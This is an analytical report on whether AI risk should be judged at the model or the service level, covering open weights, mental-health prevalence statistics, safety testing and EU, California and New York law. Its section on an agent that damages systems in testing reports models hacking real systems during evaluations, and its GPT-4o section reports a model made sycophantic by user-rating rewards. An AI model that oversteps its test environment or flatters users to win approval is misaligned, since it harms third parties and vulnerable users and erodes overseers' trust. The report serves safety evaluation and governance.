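A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up its filters, its monitoring and its power to suspend accounts. ThreatDown, a security vendor, counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that their makers label "guardrail-free", according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. They had 22 million downloads in 30 days. The label does not prove that a model is dangerous, and one person may download many models, but these models are clearly easy to find.

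This case supports O'Keefe's view. The developer has to decide before release, using evidence about the model, and any lasting protection has to be in the weights. The University of Oxford reports that researchers removed material on biological threats from a model's training data, so that it had no basis for acquiring the dangerous ability. The model resisted further training on up to 25,000 papers on subjects such as virology and bioweapons, and the method was over ten times more effective than the best earlier ones. This protection works without any information about who is asking or why.

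*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* explains that the cost of training the same model from scratch limits how much any safeguard can achieve, because an attacker has no reason to remove a safeguard if training is cheaper. Removing biology papers from the training data also does nothing about phishing, which requires only fluent writing.

Narayanan and Kapoor think public weights may matter less than people fear if most defences are outside the model. They would ask how much risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools make possible. With a larger group, they found that the added risk was low for automated detection of software flaws and substantial for non-consensual intimate images. The finding on software flaws needs to be re-examined now that Astra has built working attacks on a hardened browser.

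They restated their position in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They argue that restrictions on models provide only a short delay, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They want governments to invest in defences, such as screening synthetic biology orders better and helping hospitals find weaknesses in their computer systems. If they are right about the delay, early tests of closed models are especially valuable, because defenders can use them to learn which capabilities will soon be available to everyone.

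### An agent that does damage in testing

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal evaluation, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it to both the models' behaviour and gaps in the company's safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the victims of such harm may be organisations that do not train, evaluate or host the model.

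Korzekwa warned about this kind of harm in 2023. No customer was using a service, so a framework that controlled only services would have missed it. The case is also awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor's main recommendation, because they focused on attackers who use a model's output and said little about a model that carries out an attack itself.

The test environment, the model's network access and the quality of monitoring all affect whether an agent can reach a real target, so the danger was not necessarily all in the weights. These factors are parts of a system, even if the company never offers that system to the public.

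*AI Safety Is a Category Error* defends the system view with an extreme example. If an engineer designs an image classifier that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", fears about that deployment are misplaced, however intelligent the underlying model is. The argument is convincing as long as the restriction holds. An agent skilled at finding security flaws may be able to break out of a looser restriction, so the engineer needs to know what the model can do before deciding how to contain it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further and disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's later view that control is enough without alignment (making the model itself behave as intended).

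### A companion app with a weak model

Now suppose the operator of the romantic companion app uses a small, old model that is far below every capability threshold. The app remembers a user's worst evenings and messages him at midnight if he has been away. When he says he needs to sleep, the persona sounds hurt. Over several months he becomes emotionally dependent on it.

Traditional safety work concentrated on failures and assumed that a working system was safe. Downstream engineering also considers the safety of the intended function, which McDermid and colleagues describe as assessing whether a system is safe if it operates as intended. A companion app designed to maximise the time people spend with it, for example, could harm them even if it worked perfectly and nobody misused it.

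The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* draws a comparison with cars, whose manufacturers must account for failures caused by "ordinary abuse" even if a contract prohibits it. By the same reasoning, an operator should expect some lonely users to talk to an AI companion all night, whatever the terms of service say. The essay also notes that long conversations can make safety training less effective, a problem that content filters on a model's outputs do not solve.

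The model therefore still matters. If it becomes less careful after hours of conversation in every app that uses it, its developer is probably in the best position to fix the problem. But the operator chose the midnight messages and the persona, and no test of the weights would reveal either. Lawsuits over companion apps have drawn attention to such choices, but Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay barely touches on this kind of harm. Such harm supports their conclusion for a different reason from theirs, which is that much of the danger comes from parts of the service outside the model.

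### Which risks the model can settle

A developer can rule out a risk by examining the model alone if the harm requires an ability the model lacks. If a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, even with good tools and no refusals, it will not be able to do so as a homework tutor. This is the best argument for the full-strength tests in the companies' frameworks. The argument holds only if testers have found everything the model can do, and giving the model a new tool may require another test.

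If a model can cause a particular harm, the risk usually depends on who can use the model and what safeguards surround it. A capability test is of little use when the harm requires no unusual ability.

| What is needed to judge the risk | Examples |
|---|---|
| The model alone | Images that are harmful in themselves; a weapons threat that requires an ability the model lacks |
| Evidence from use | An ordinary email that serves a fraud; dependence caused by an app's persona, reminders or age policy |
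| Both | Health advice to vulnerable people; cyberattacks using a capable hosted model; damage by an agent in testing |

The safety of releasing a model's weights publicly depends on both the model and the circumstances of its release. The developer has to judge the model beforehand because it may have no control afterwards, but the added risk also depends on what other models can do and how well potential victims can defend themselves.

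When a risk requires evidence about both the model and its setting, a company has to examine the two together. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) recommends testing the interfaces people use as well as the API, and repeating the tests, because a model may refuse a question on one run and answer it on the next. For an agent in development, the setting is the test environment, which the company has to examine before the test begins.

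## Measuring risk in a deployed product

Testers who send prompts to a chatbot learn how often it gives bad replies in their tests. To estimate the risk of a service, its operator also has to know how many people use it, how often they get into situations where a bad reply is dangerous, and how much damage such a reply does. These quantities multiply:

**service risk = N × d × f × h**

- N is the number of people exposed to the service in some period, such as a week;
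- d is the rate of dangerous situations, for example the share of users who talk about killing themselves;
- f is the rate at which the service fails in those situations;
- h is the average harm per failure.

Suppose a homework tutor and a romantic companion app use the same model, have a million users each, and fail in 1% of dangerous conversations. If one in 10,000 tutor users and one in 100 companion users have such a conversation in a given month, the tutor will fail about once that month and the companion app about 100 times.

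The formula uses averages, which can mislead when the same people are at high risk for several reasons. The loneliest users may have the longest conversations, get bad replies most often, and be harmed most by them. An operator can correct for this by calculating the risk for each group separately and adding the results.

### How much a clean test can rule out

Suppose testers run 3,000 conversations with simulated suicidal users and find no failures. If the true failure rate is f, the probability of this result is (1 − f)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when f is about 0.1%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. A common shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide three by the number of tests when none fail.

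A failure rate of 0.1% would be excellent for most products, but it can still mean many failures at ChatGPT's scale. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts ChatGPT's users at more than one billion a week. If 0.15% of them have a conversation that shows signs of suicidal planning, an estimate discussed below, that is about 1.5 million people. With one such conversation each, a 0.1% failure rate would mean about 1,500 failures a week.

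This is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. To lower the limit to 15 failures, the testers would need about 300,000 conversations without a failure. If they had found one failure in their 3,000 tests, the limit would be about 2,400.

The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are a fair sample of real ones. Kasirzadeh (2024) warned in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* that the two can differ substantially. If real users write in slang, switch languages or only hint at their plans, 3,000 plainly worded test prompts without a failure prove much less.

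### Why rare situations are hard to detect

An operator can't read a billion people's conversations, so it uses a classifier to find the dangerous ones. Two numbers describe how good a classifier is. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone. Take a classifier with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and apply it to a million users of whom 0.15% are at risk:

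| | At risk | Not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 |

The classifier flags 11,410 people, but only 1,425 of them are at risk, so about one flag in eight is correct. So many people are not at risk that wrongly flagging even 1% of them produces far more flags than the real cases do.

Whether seven false alarms for every correct one is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Showing a helpline number to seven people who don't need it does little harm, but sending that many false alarms to parents or the police could do real damage and might lead people to ignore the alarms.

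Checking flagged users with a second classifier reduces false alarms. If the second classifier were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 93% of the remaining alarms would be correct. It would also miss some people whom the first had caught, so the two together would find about 90% of those at risk. In practice, two classifiers often make the same mistakes, such as flagging a novelist who is writing a suicide scene, which reduces the gain.

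Rarity also makes it hard to estimate how common a problem is. In the example, the classifier flags 1.14% of users, nearly eight times the true share. The operator can correct for this if it knows the classifier's error rates exactly. But if it assumes a specificity of 98.9% when the true figure is 99%, the corrected estimate falls from 0.15% to about 0.04% and leaves out more than two thirds of the people at risk.

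### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known figures on prevalence, the share of users or messages affected by a problem. OpenAI defined three kinds of sensitive conversation, estimated how common each was in real use, and measured how ChatGPT's replies changed after an update on October 3, 2025. It compared the updated model with the August 15 version in real use and in automated tests. It also had clinicians compare the updated model's replies with those of GPT-4o, an older model.

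| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users per week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in poor replies, real use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in poor replies, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Good replies in automated tests, before and after | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

The Decoder calculated that about 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time might show signs of psychosis or mania each week, and 1.2 million might show signs of suicidal planning. The groups overlap, so adding the two figures would count some people twice.

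The 0.15% figure for suicide covers only users who gave explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The user figure might therefore miss someone who gives away a pet and asks how to close a bank account. OpenAI warned that these situations are so rare that small differences in method can change the estimates significantly. It explained the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms in a footnote, but its post doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity of its detectors. Nobody outside the company can therefore work out how far the published figures might be from the true ones.

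All three measures of ChatGPT's replies improved, which is decent evidence that the update helped. The size of the improvement is harder to judge. OpenAI counts a reply as poor if it does not fully comply with the company's own guidelines, so a poor reply could do anything from omitting a helpline number to encouraging a delusion. OpenAI also did not publish the starting rate from which poor replies fell by 65%. If ChatGPT had previously given poor replies in 10% of suicidal conversations, it would now do so in 3.5%, or 42,000 of the 1.2 million such conversations each week. If the starting rate had been 1%, the weekly number would now be 4,200.

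The automated tests can't provide the missing rate either. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the 9% rate of poor replies in its suicide test is not a reliable estimate of the rate in ordinary use. Such a test is useful for comparing two versions of a model, but it gives the wrong value of f for the formula.

Even experts disagree about what counts as a failure. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge the same replies as desirable or undesirable, the clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because one psychiatrist may want an immediate referral where another would first ask a question. Two careful teams could therefore report quite different failure rates for the same service.

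### Tests with simulated users

OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, a public set of test conversations that more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped build, on September 23, 2026. According to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), the experts came from 22 countries, and the set has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, with 5,262 weighted criteria for grading the replies. The simulated users include teenagers, adults and caregivers.

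Earlier tests mostly covered emergencies. OpenAI wanted to include the much larger number of conversations about things like stress or a difficult relationship, so the set ranges from everyday problems to acute crises. This range suits a deployed service, since a companion app may do most of its harm in conversations where nobody is in immediate danger. Because the test is public, other companies and researchers can run the same conversations and compare results, but developers can also train on it. The test also doesn't measure how often each situation occurs among real users.

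Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that six major models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than unclear cases. Mpathic, a company that tests AI in high-risk conversations, ran the models through 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long and designed by a group of 50 licensed clinicians. The models also took a separate test on eating disorders, which included users who presented their symptoms as discipline or fitness.

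The largest outside test so far comes from Transluce, a research organisation that studies how AI models behave. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 157 invented users and 77 model variants. Over 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours that automated judges looked for. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. They almost never endorsed suicide, but some helped with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own death, and a few helped with farewell notes.

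Transluce also compared the API with consumer apps. It found that, apart from showing banners with helpline numbers, the apps were not generally safer. So at least for these behaviours, API tests may be a fair guide to the replies people get.

Most of these tests use another language model as the judge, which again makes rare failures hard to measure. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models for *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* and had experts check some of the automated scores. In 83.3% of the cases reviewed, most of the experts agreed with the judge. That level of agreement is enough to show that the models avoided undesirable behaviour only about half the time (53.1%). But a judge that differs from experts in one case out of six can't establish a failure rate of one in 1,000 unless people check the cases it flags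 and a sample of those it doesn't. The ranking of the models also changed with the age of the simulated user and the weight given to each behaviour, so a single score for a service would partly reflect the choices of whoever calculated it.

### Conversations that last for hours

A service has more chances to fail in a long conversation. Suppose each reply has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, whatever came before it. The chance of at least one dangerous reply is about 1.5% over 15 replies and 18% over 200. If the model also becomes less careful as the conversation goes on, the chance over 200 replies will be higher than 18%.

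An earlier assessment by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, found that ChatGPT became less safe during long conversations. OpenAI has described such conversations as particularly challenging. For its October 2025 update, it tested its models on realistic long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong, and estimated that the latest models stayed over 95% reliable. That was an improvement, but one failure in 20 would still be a lot for a user in crisis, even on a test designed to be hard.

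Short tests can easily miss harm that develops over a long conversation. Mpathic's role plays end after 15 turns at most, and Transluce's conversations averaged roughly 20 messages, judging by the totals it reports. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for an hour and a half may exchange more than 150 messages. Each reply can also look acceptable on its own while the conversation as a whole does harm, for instance when a persona agrees a little more each time with a user's belief that his family is plotting against him.

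OpenAI's safeguards already combine warning signs from several conversations, but the company has said that recognising risks that build up over time is a difficult, long-term challenge, because the signs can be subtle or hidden in ordinary conversation. It has also developed evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. These should give a better value for f, but the simulated user has to change over the conversation as a real person would, and this is hard to check for a person who becomes ill over several months.

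### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An operator can also test a new version on some real users before releasing it to everyone. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time, but the version it released flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a harmful change can pass a company's checks.

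OpenAI updates released models partly through reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each answer. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users' ratings probably made the model more sycophantic, according to the same assessment, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

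The update then went through several kinds of review:

| Check | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | No test for sycophancy |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Did not block it | Mostly aimed at malicious users |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt the model was slightly "off" | Sycophancy was not on the list of things to look for |
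| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it | Measured approval and use, not effects on the user |

OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not made this research part of its release process. When the metrics looked good but a few testers felt vaguely uneasy, staff relied on the metrics, a decision the company later said was wrong.

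The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people could have talked for several days with a model that OpenAI considered a risk to mental health.

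The A/B test measured what users liked, and a flattering model does well on that measure, so more users or a longer trial would probably have made the wrong result look more certain. The test would have needed a different measure, such as how often the model supported a plainly bad decision, or whether people felt worse after a week.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, deception, reliability and hallucination (the invention of facts) as reasons to block a release, even if it can't measure them precisely and A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an opt-in trial phase for users to give feedback. It had released this update without an announcement, and promised to explain the known limitations of small updates. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other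 than suicide to its standard tests for new models.

These changes were substantial, and the promise to block releases resembles a deployment cap for behaviour. But OpenAI did not say how much sycophancy would block a release, and the Preparedness Framework still does not require a new assessment when a model's personality changes.

### What changed with ChatGPT for Teens

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, which it turns on for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to users aged 13 to 17. The product consists of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features rather than a separate model, so any test of it tests a service. Common Sense Media had just finished a round of tests on teenage accounts. It repeated them between August 25 and September 28 and published the comparison in October as *ChatGPT for Teens*.

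Across both rounds the testers sent more than 4,000 prompts. Of 390 different prompts about mental health, three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided beforehand that 201 called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. The testers sent these from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent's account:

| ChatGPT's reply to the 201 prompts | Before | After |
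|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six replies and could easily be chance. The drop in hotline referrals is larger and was concentrated in a few subjects. Referrals fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm. Replies about substance use improved from 4% to 58%. The clinicians also thought much of the advice was sound, and ChatGPT generally refused to give methods of self-harm or help with extreme dieting.

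Because Common Sense Media ran the tests one after the other, a change in the underlying model could have caused some of the differences. It acknowledges this, and that it did not measure how closely its graders agreed. It tested only from the San Francisco Bay Area and did not test voice mode. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the new teen settings made replies worse, but better evidence that a 13-year-old in crisis would often have got no referral in either period.

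Tests of features outside the model matter more for judging a service. OpenAI offers to notify a linked parent when a teenager's conversations suggest a serious risk. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts and held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but received no notifications. In longer rounds of testing, they received four notifications, from accounts that had sent hundreds of prompts over several weeks. One came three days after the first serious disclosure.

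OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before notifications work. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time and others for longer, so the delay explains only part of the result. A dozen accounts are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but if, say, 12 independent attempts produce no notifications, one can be 95% confident that the feature works in less than about a quarter of such cases.

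The testers also posed as young teenagers on accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, mentioned middle school and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but the service never switched the accounts to the teen version. The other safeguards, such as parental alerts and stricter content settings, can't protect a child whose account is treated as an adult's. A company that measures f only on correctly registered accounts will therefore underestimate it for teenagers as a whole.

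Some false alarms came from ChatGPT itself rather than a classifier. The experts judged that none of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one for 27 of the 30. A teenager who keeps getting hotline numbers when asking about homework and concentration may stop reading them.

Common Sense Media rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18. Its tests showed serious gaps between what parents might expect and what the service does. The rating combines those results with a judgement about how severe each harm would be. The testers did not follow any real teenagers to see what happened to them.

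### Whether heavy use causes dependence

None of the evidence so far measures h, the harm that follows a failure, because simulated users can't be harmed and real users rarely tell the company what happened next. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI came closer to measuring it with a 2025 randomised trial that had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks.

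The researchers randomly assigned each person to use the chatbot through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning use that a person struggles to control.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study, whichever group they were in. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to lower dependence compared with open-ended ones. Among heavy users, non-personal conversation was associated with greater dependence, which gives some reason to doubt that an affectionate companion must be riskier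 than a general assistant.

The trial assigned voice and conversation type at random, so it can support causal claims about them. It can't show that heavy use causes loneliness, because participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may use chatbots more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ordinary use is better or worse than none.

The trial's size is another limit. If a service seriously harms 0.15% of its users, a trial with 981 participants would include only one or two of them. OpenAI's companion analysis of more than three million ChatGPT conversations found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations, so an average across all users could look reassuring even if a few were doing badly.

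A company with a large service could run a much more sensitive trial. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 0.15% to 0.12% in the share of users with signs of dependence, it would need about 235,000 people in each group. A trial of that size is far beyond a university's budget, but it would involve only a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. The operator could, for example, turn off late-night messages for one group and compare the two after three months. The trial would need an ethical review and a better measure of well-being than time spent in the app.

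### Studying real conversations without reading them

A company can only test for problems it has thought of, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it needed one. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a tool of the same name that Anthropic built partly to find patterns nobody had listed in advance.

Clio first has a language model summarise each conversation, with instructions to leave out anything that could identify the user. Software then converts each summary into a list of numbers and groups summaries whose numbers are close together, so requests for help with a breakup might form one cluster and requests for help with a spreadsheet another. Next, a model writes a title and description for each cluster. Finally, the system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that staff can explore without seeing the conversations. It discards clusters that come from too few accounts,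 and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private details.

When the researchers tested Clio on synthetic conversations whose subjects they knew, it recovered the distribution of subjects with 94% accuracy. They also used it on a million real conversations with Claude. In one case Clio revealed a network of accounts producing text to manipulate search rankings, although no single conversation had broken the rules. A similar analysis could show that users of a companion app often apologise to it for going to sleep.

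Clio's privacy protections limit what it can find. If only five people in a month describe a new and dangerous kind of delusion, the system may discard their cluster as too small. Summaries also lose detail, and a model that misses a subtle sign of suicide risk in a conversation will probably miss it in a summary too. Clio is therefore better at discovering common, unexpected uses than at counting rare emergencies. Counting those still requires a classifier with known error rates.

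Anthropic has since used the same approach to study possible harm more directly. In 2025 it estimated that people used Claude for emotional purposes, such as seeking advice or companionship, in 2.9% of conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential for this in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, though the rate was higher when users discussed relationships and lifestyle. Users rated conversations with potential for distortion more highly than others, which fits OpenAI's experience with the thumbs-up button.

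The researchers could identify the potential for harm but not whether harm occurred. A user who sends his wife a message Claude wrote may regret it or be glad he did, and in most cases he won't return to the chat to say so.

### What outsiders can repeat

OpenAI wrote the definitions behind its prevalence estimates, built the detectors, chose which traffic to measure and reported the result. An outsider can check the arithmetic but can't apply the same detector to the same conversations. OpenAI warned that future measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones because it keeps refining its definitions and methods. Refining them is sensible, but if the reported share of users at risk fell by half next year, readers would have trouble telling whether the service had become safer or the definition had narrowed.

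Companies have good reasons not to publish raw conversations. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and removing names from a long conversation about an illness or a marriage may not make it anonymous. Companies could still publish more data without exposing anyone, including the error rates of their detectors and the absolute share of poor replies. They could also let independent clinicians grade a sample of conversations under strict controls.

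OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. Transluce used it to make its simulated users more realistic, then released it as a dataset. Both companies and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to compare their apps with their APIs. Transluce published its transcripts, its scores and a template of the agreements it had signed with the companies, so others can check how it reached its results. However, it still needed the companies' permission for the most informative parts of the work.

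Outsiders also cannot test an earlier version of a service once its operator has changed it. Transluce could test GPT-4o only through the API because OpenAI no longer offered it in ChatGPT. The model may have behaved differently in ChatGPT, with different instructions and safeguards. This matters for the court cases over users' deaths, which often concern versions of a service that no longer exist.

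Researchers need no permission to test a product with ordinary accounts, and others can repeat their tests. Anyone can run the open-source test that Bentley (2026) describes, which checks how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Common Sense Media set out its methods and let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors, but gave it no say over the findings. Tech Policy Press lists Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among the funders of Common Sense Media's testing institute, so the institute isn't entirely separate from the industry.

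Outsiders can use such tests to estimate f for the situations they choose. They can't measure d, because only the operator sees how often those situations arise, and they can't tell how many teenagers are affected by a fault found on a dozen test accounts. Common Sense Media has asked OpenAI to share its internal safety definitions and results, and to let independent testers examine products before and after release. The group found that OpenAI had published no safety data for individual teen features, so parents have no figure for how often the alerts work.

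## Laws that regulate models and laws that regulate services

Common Sense Media could only ask OpenAI for its internal safety results. Lawmakers can require companies to disclose such information, and several have. The required disclosures depend on whether a law applies to the company as a model developer or as a service provider. OpenAI is both, so it must follow two sets of rules that define harm very differently.

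### Europe's rules for the most advanced models

The EU AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and be used in many products. The strictest duties apply to models with **systemic risk**. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, and the European Commission can add other models. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

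The EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on a model. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition does not require a minimum number of deaths. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test the model, assess and reduce these risks, keep the model secure, and report serious incidents.

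The European Commission published a voluntary code in July 2025 that spells out how to do this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers. The Commission notes that the chapter concerns only the few companies whose models are in the top group. xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined to sign any of the code. A company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

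In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI uses the same four categories in its Frontier Governance Framework. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. An appendix gives examples, including risks to public mental health and risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

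The Code leaves more room for service-level harm than the companies' own frameworks do. It also treats speed and irreversibility as factors that help show a risk is systemic, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a risk to have one or the other. A signatory to the Code therefore could not dismiss emotional dependence simply because it develops slowly, but could still argue that the risk is not specific to advanced models, since a small, old model with an affectionate persona can also make people dependent.

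### How far the Code follows a model into products

Samwald and colleagues state that the chapter is for providers of models, not of AI systems. They still expect a developer to consider, as far as it can reasonably foresee them, the system architecture and other software that the model may become part of. Tests should match the model's expected use. The listed sources of risk include access to tools, the number of users and the vulnerability of particular groups.

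A developer must also monitor the model after release. Suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs, which is roughly what Clio does. A developer that runs its own service on the model must monitor the model there too, so OpenAI has to look at how its models behave in ChatGPT as well as in the API.

This is harder when another company runs the service and the developer sees little of how people use it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the Code tries to address this by having developers monitor media reports, research and incident databases, and by requiring clear channels for other companies, users and third parties to report incidents.

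Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report on its risk assessment and safeguards, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. The developer may have to update the report if changes in how people use the model, or in the systems that contain it, undermine the report's conclusions. The broader trigger in OpenAI's newer framework comes from this requirement. But the report only has to show that systemic risks are acceptable. The developer may mention weak age checks as something that makes manipulation more dangerous, but it does not have to show that a homework tutor is safe for a thirteen-year-old.

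The rules on incidents have a much lower threshold. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health, including mental health. It then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If a developer reasonably suspects, for example, that its model's replies contributed to a user's suicide, it must tell the authorities, even though a single suicide would not be a systemic risk.

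The low threshold comes from the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) describes as a failure of an AI *system* that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms. Oddly, the Act applies the same term to developers of models, whose reports the guidance explicitly excludes. The duty to report also depends on the developer connecting a death with its model. The reports go to officials, so the public may never learn how many there were.

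### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, was the first American law on the safety of frontier models, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on such a model, or its use or release, will materially contribute to

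- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss,
- from a single incident,
- in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evades the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

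The law excludes information that is already public in much the same form. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists this among several late exemptions, including one for risks that would only reduce share value.

The last condition matters as much for services as the number of deaths. Even if a court treated 51 suicides after one faulty chatbot update as a single incident, encouraging suicide is not on the list, and California treats it as a separate crime from murder. A fully automated romance scam fits better because the list includes theft by false pretences, although the victims' losses would have to total $1 billion in one incident.

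Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report with a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They send separate summaries of the risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A false statement about catastrophic risk can break the law, so frameworks that were once voluntary now have some legal force.

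The incidents that developers must report are rarer than those they must report in Europe. They include theft of a model's weights or loss of control over the model, but only if someone dies or is injured. They also include a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators narrowed several categories to cases that result in actual harm. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so perhaps only the clause on deception could have covered it.

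New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) originally set its threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it close to California's law. It gives developers much less time to report an incident than California's law does, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

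| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit regulated | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier models, with most duties on developers that have over $500 million in annual revenue | Much as in California |
| Harm threshold | Significant impact that can spread at scale; no figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion, from a single incident of a listed kind | Much as in California |
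| What developers publish | Summaries of the framework and Model Reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Framework and transparency reports | Framework and transparency reports |
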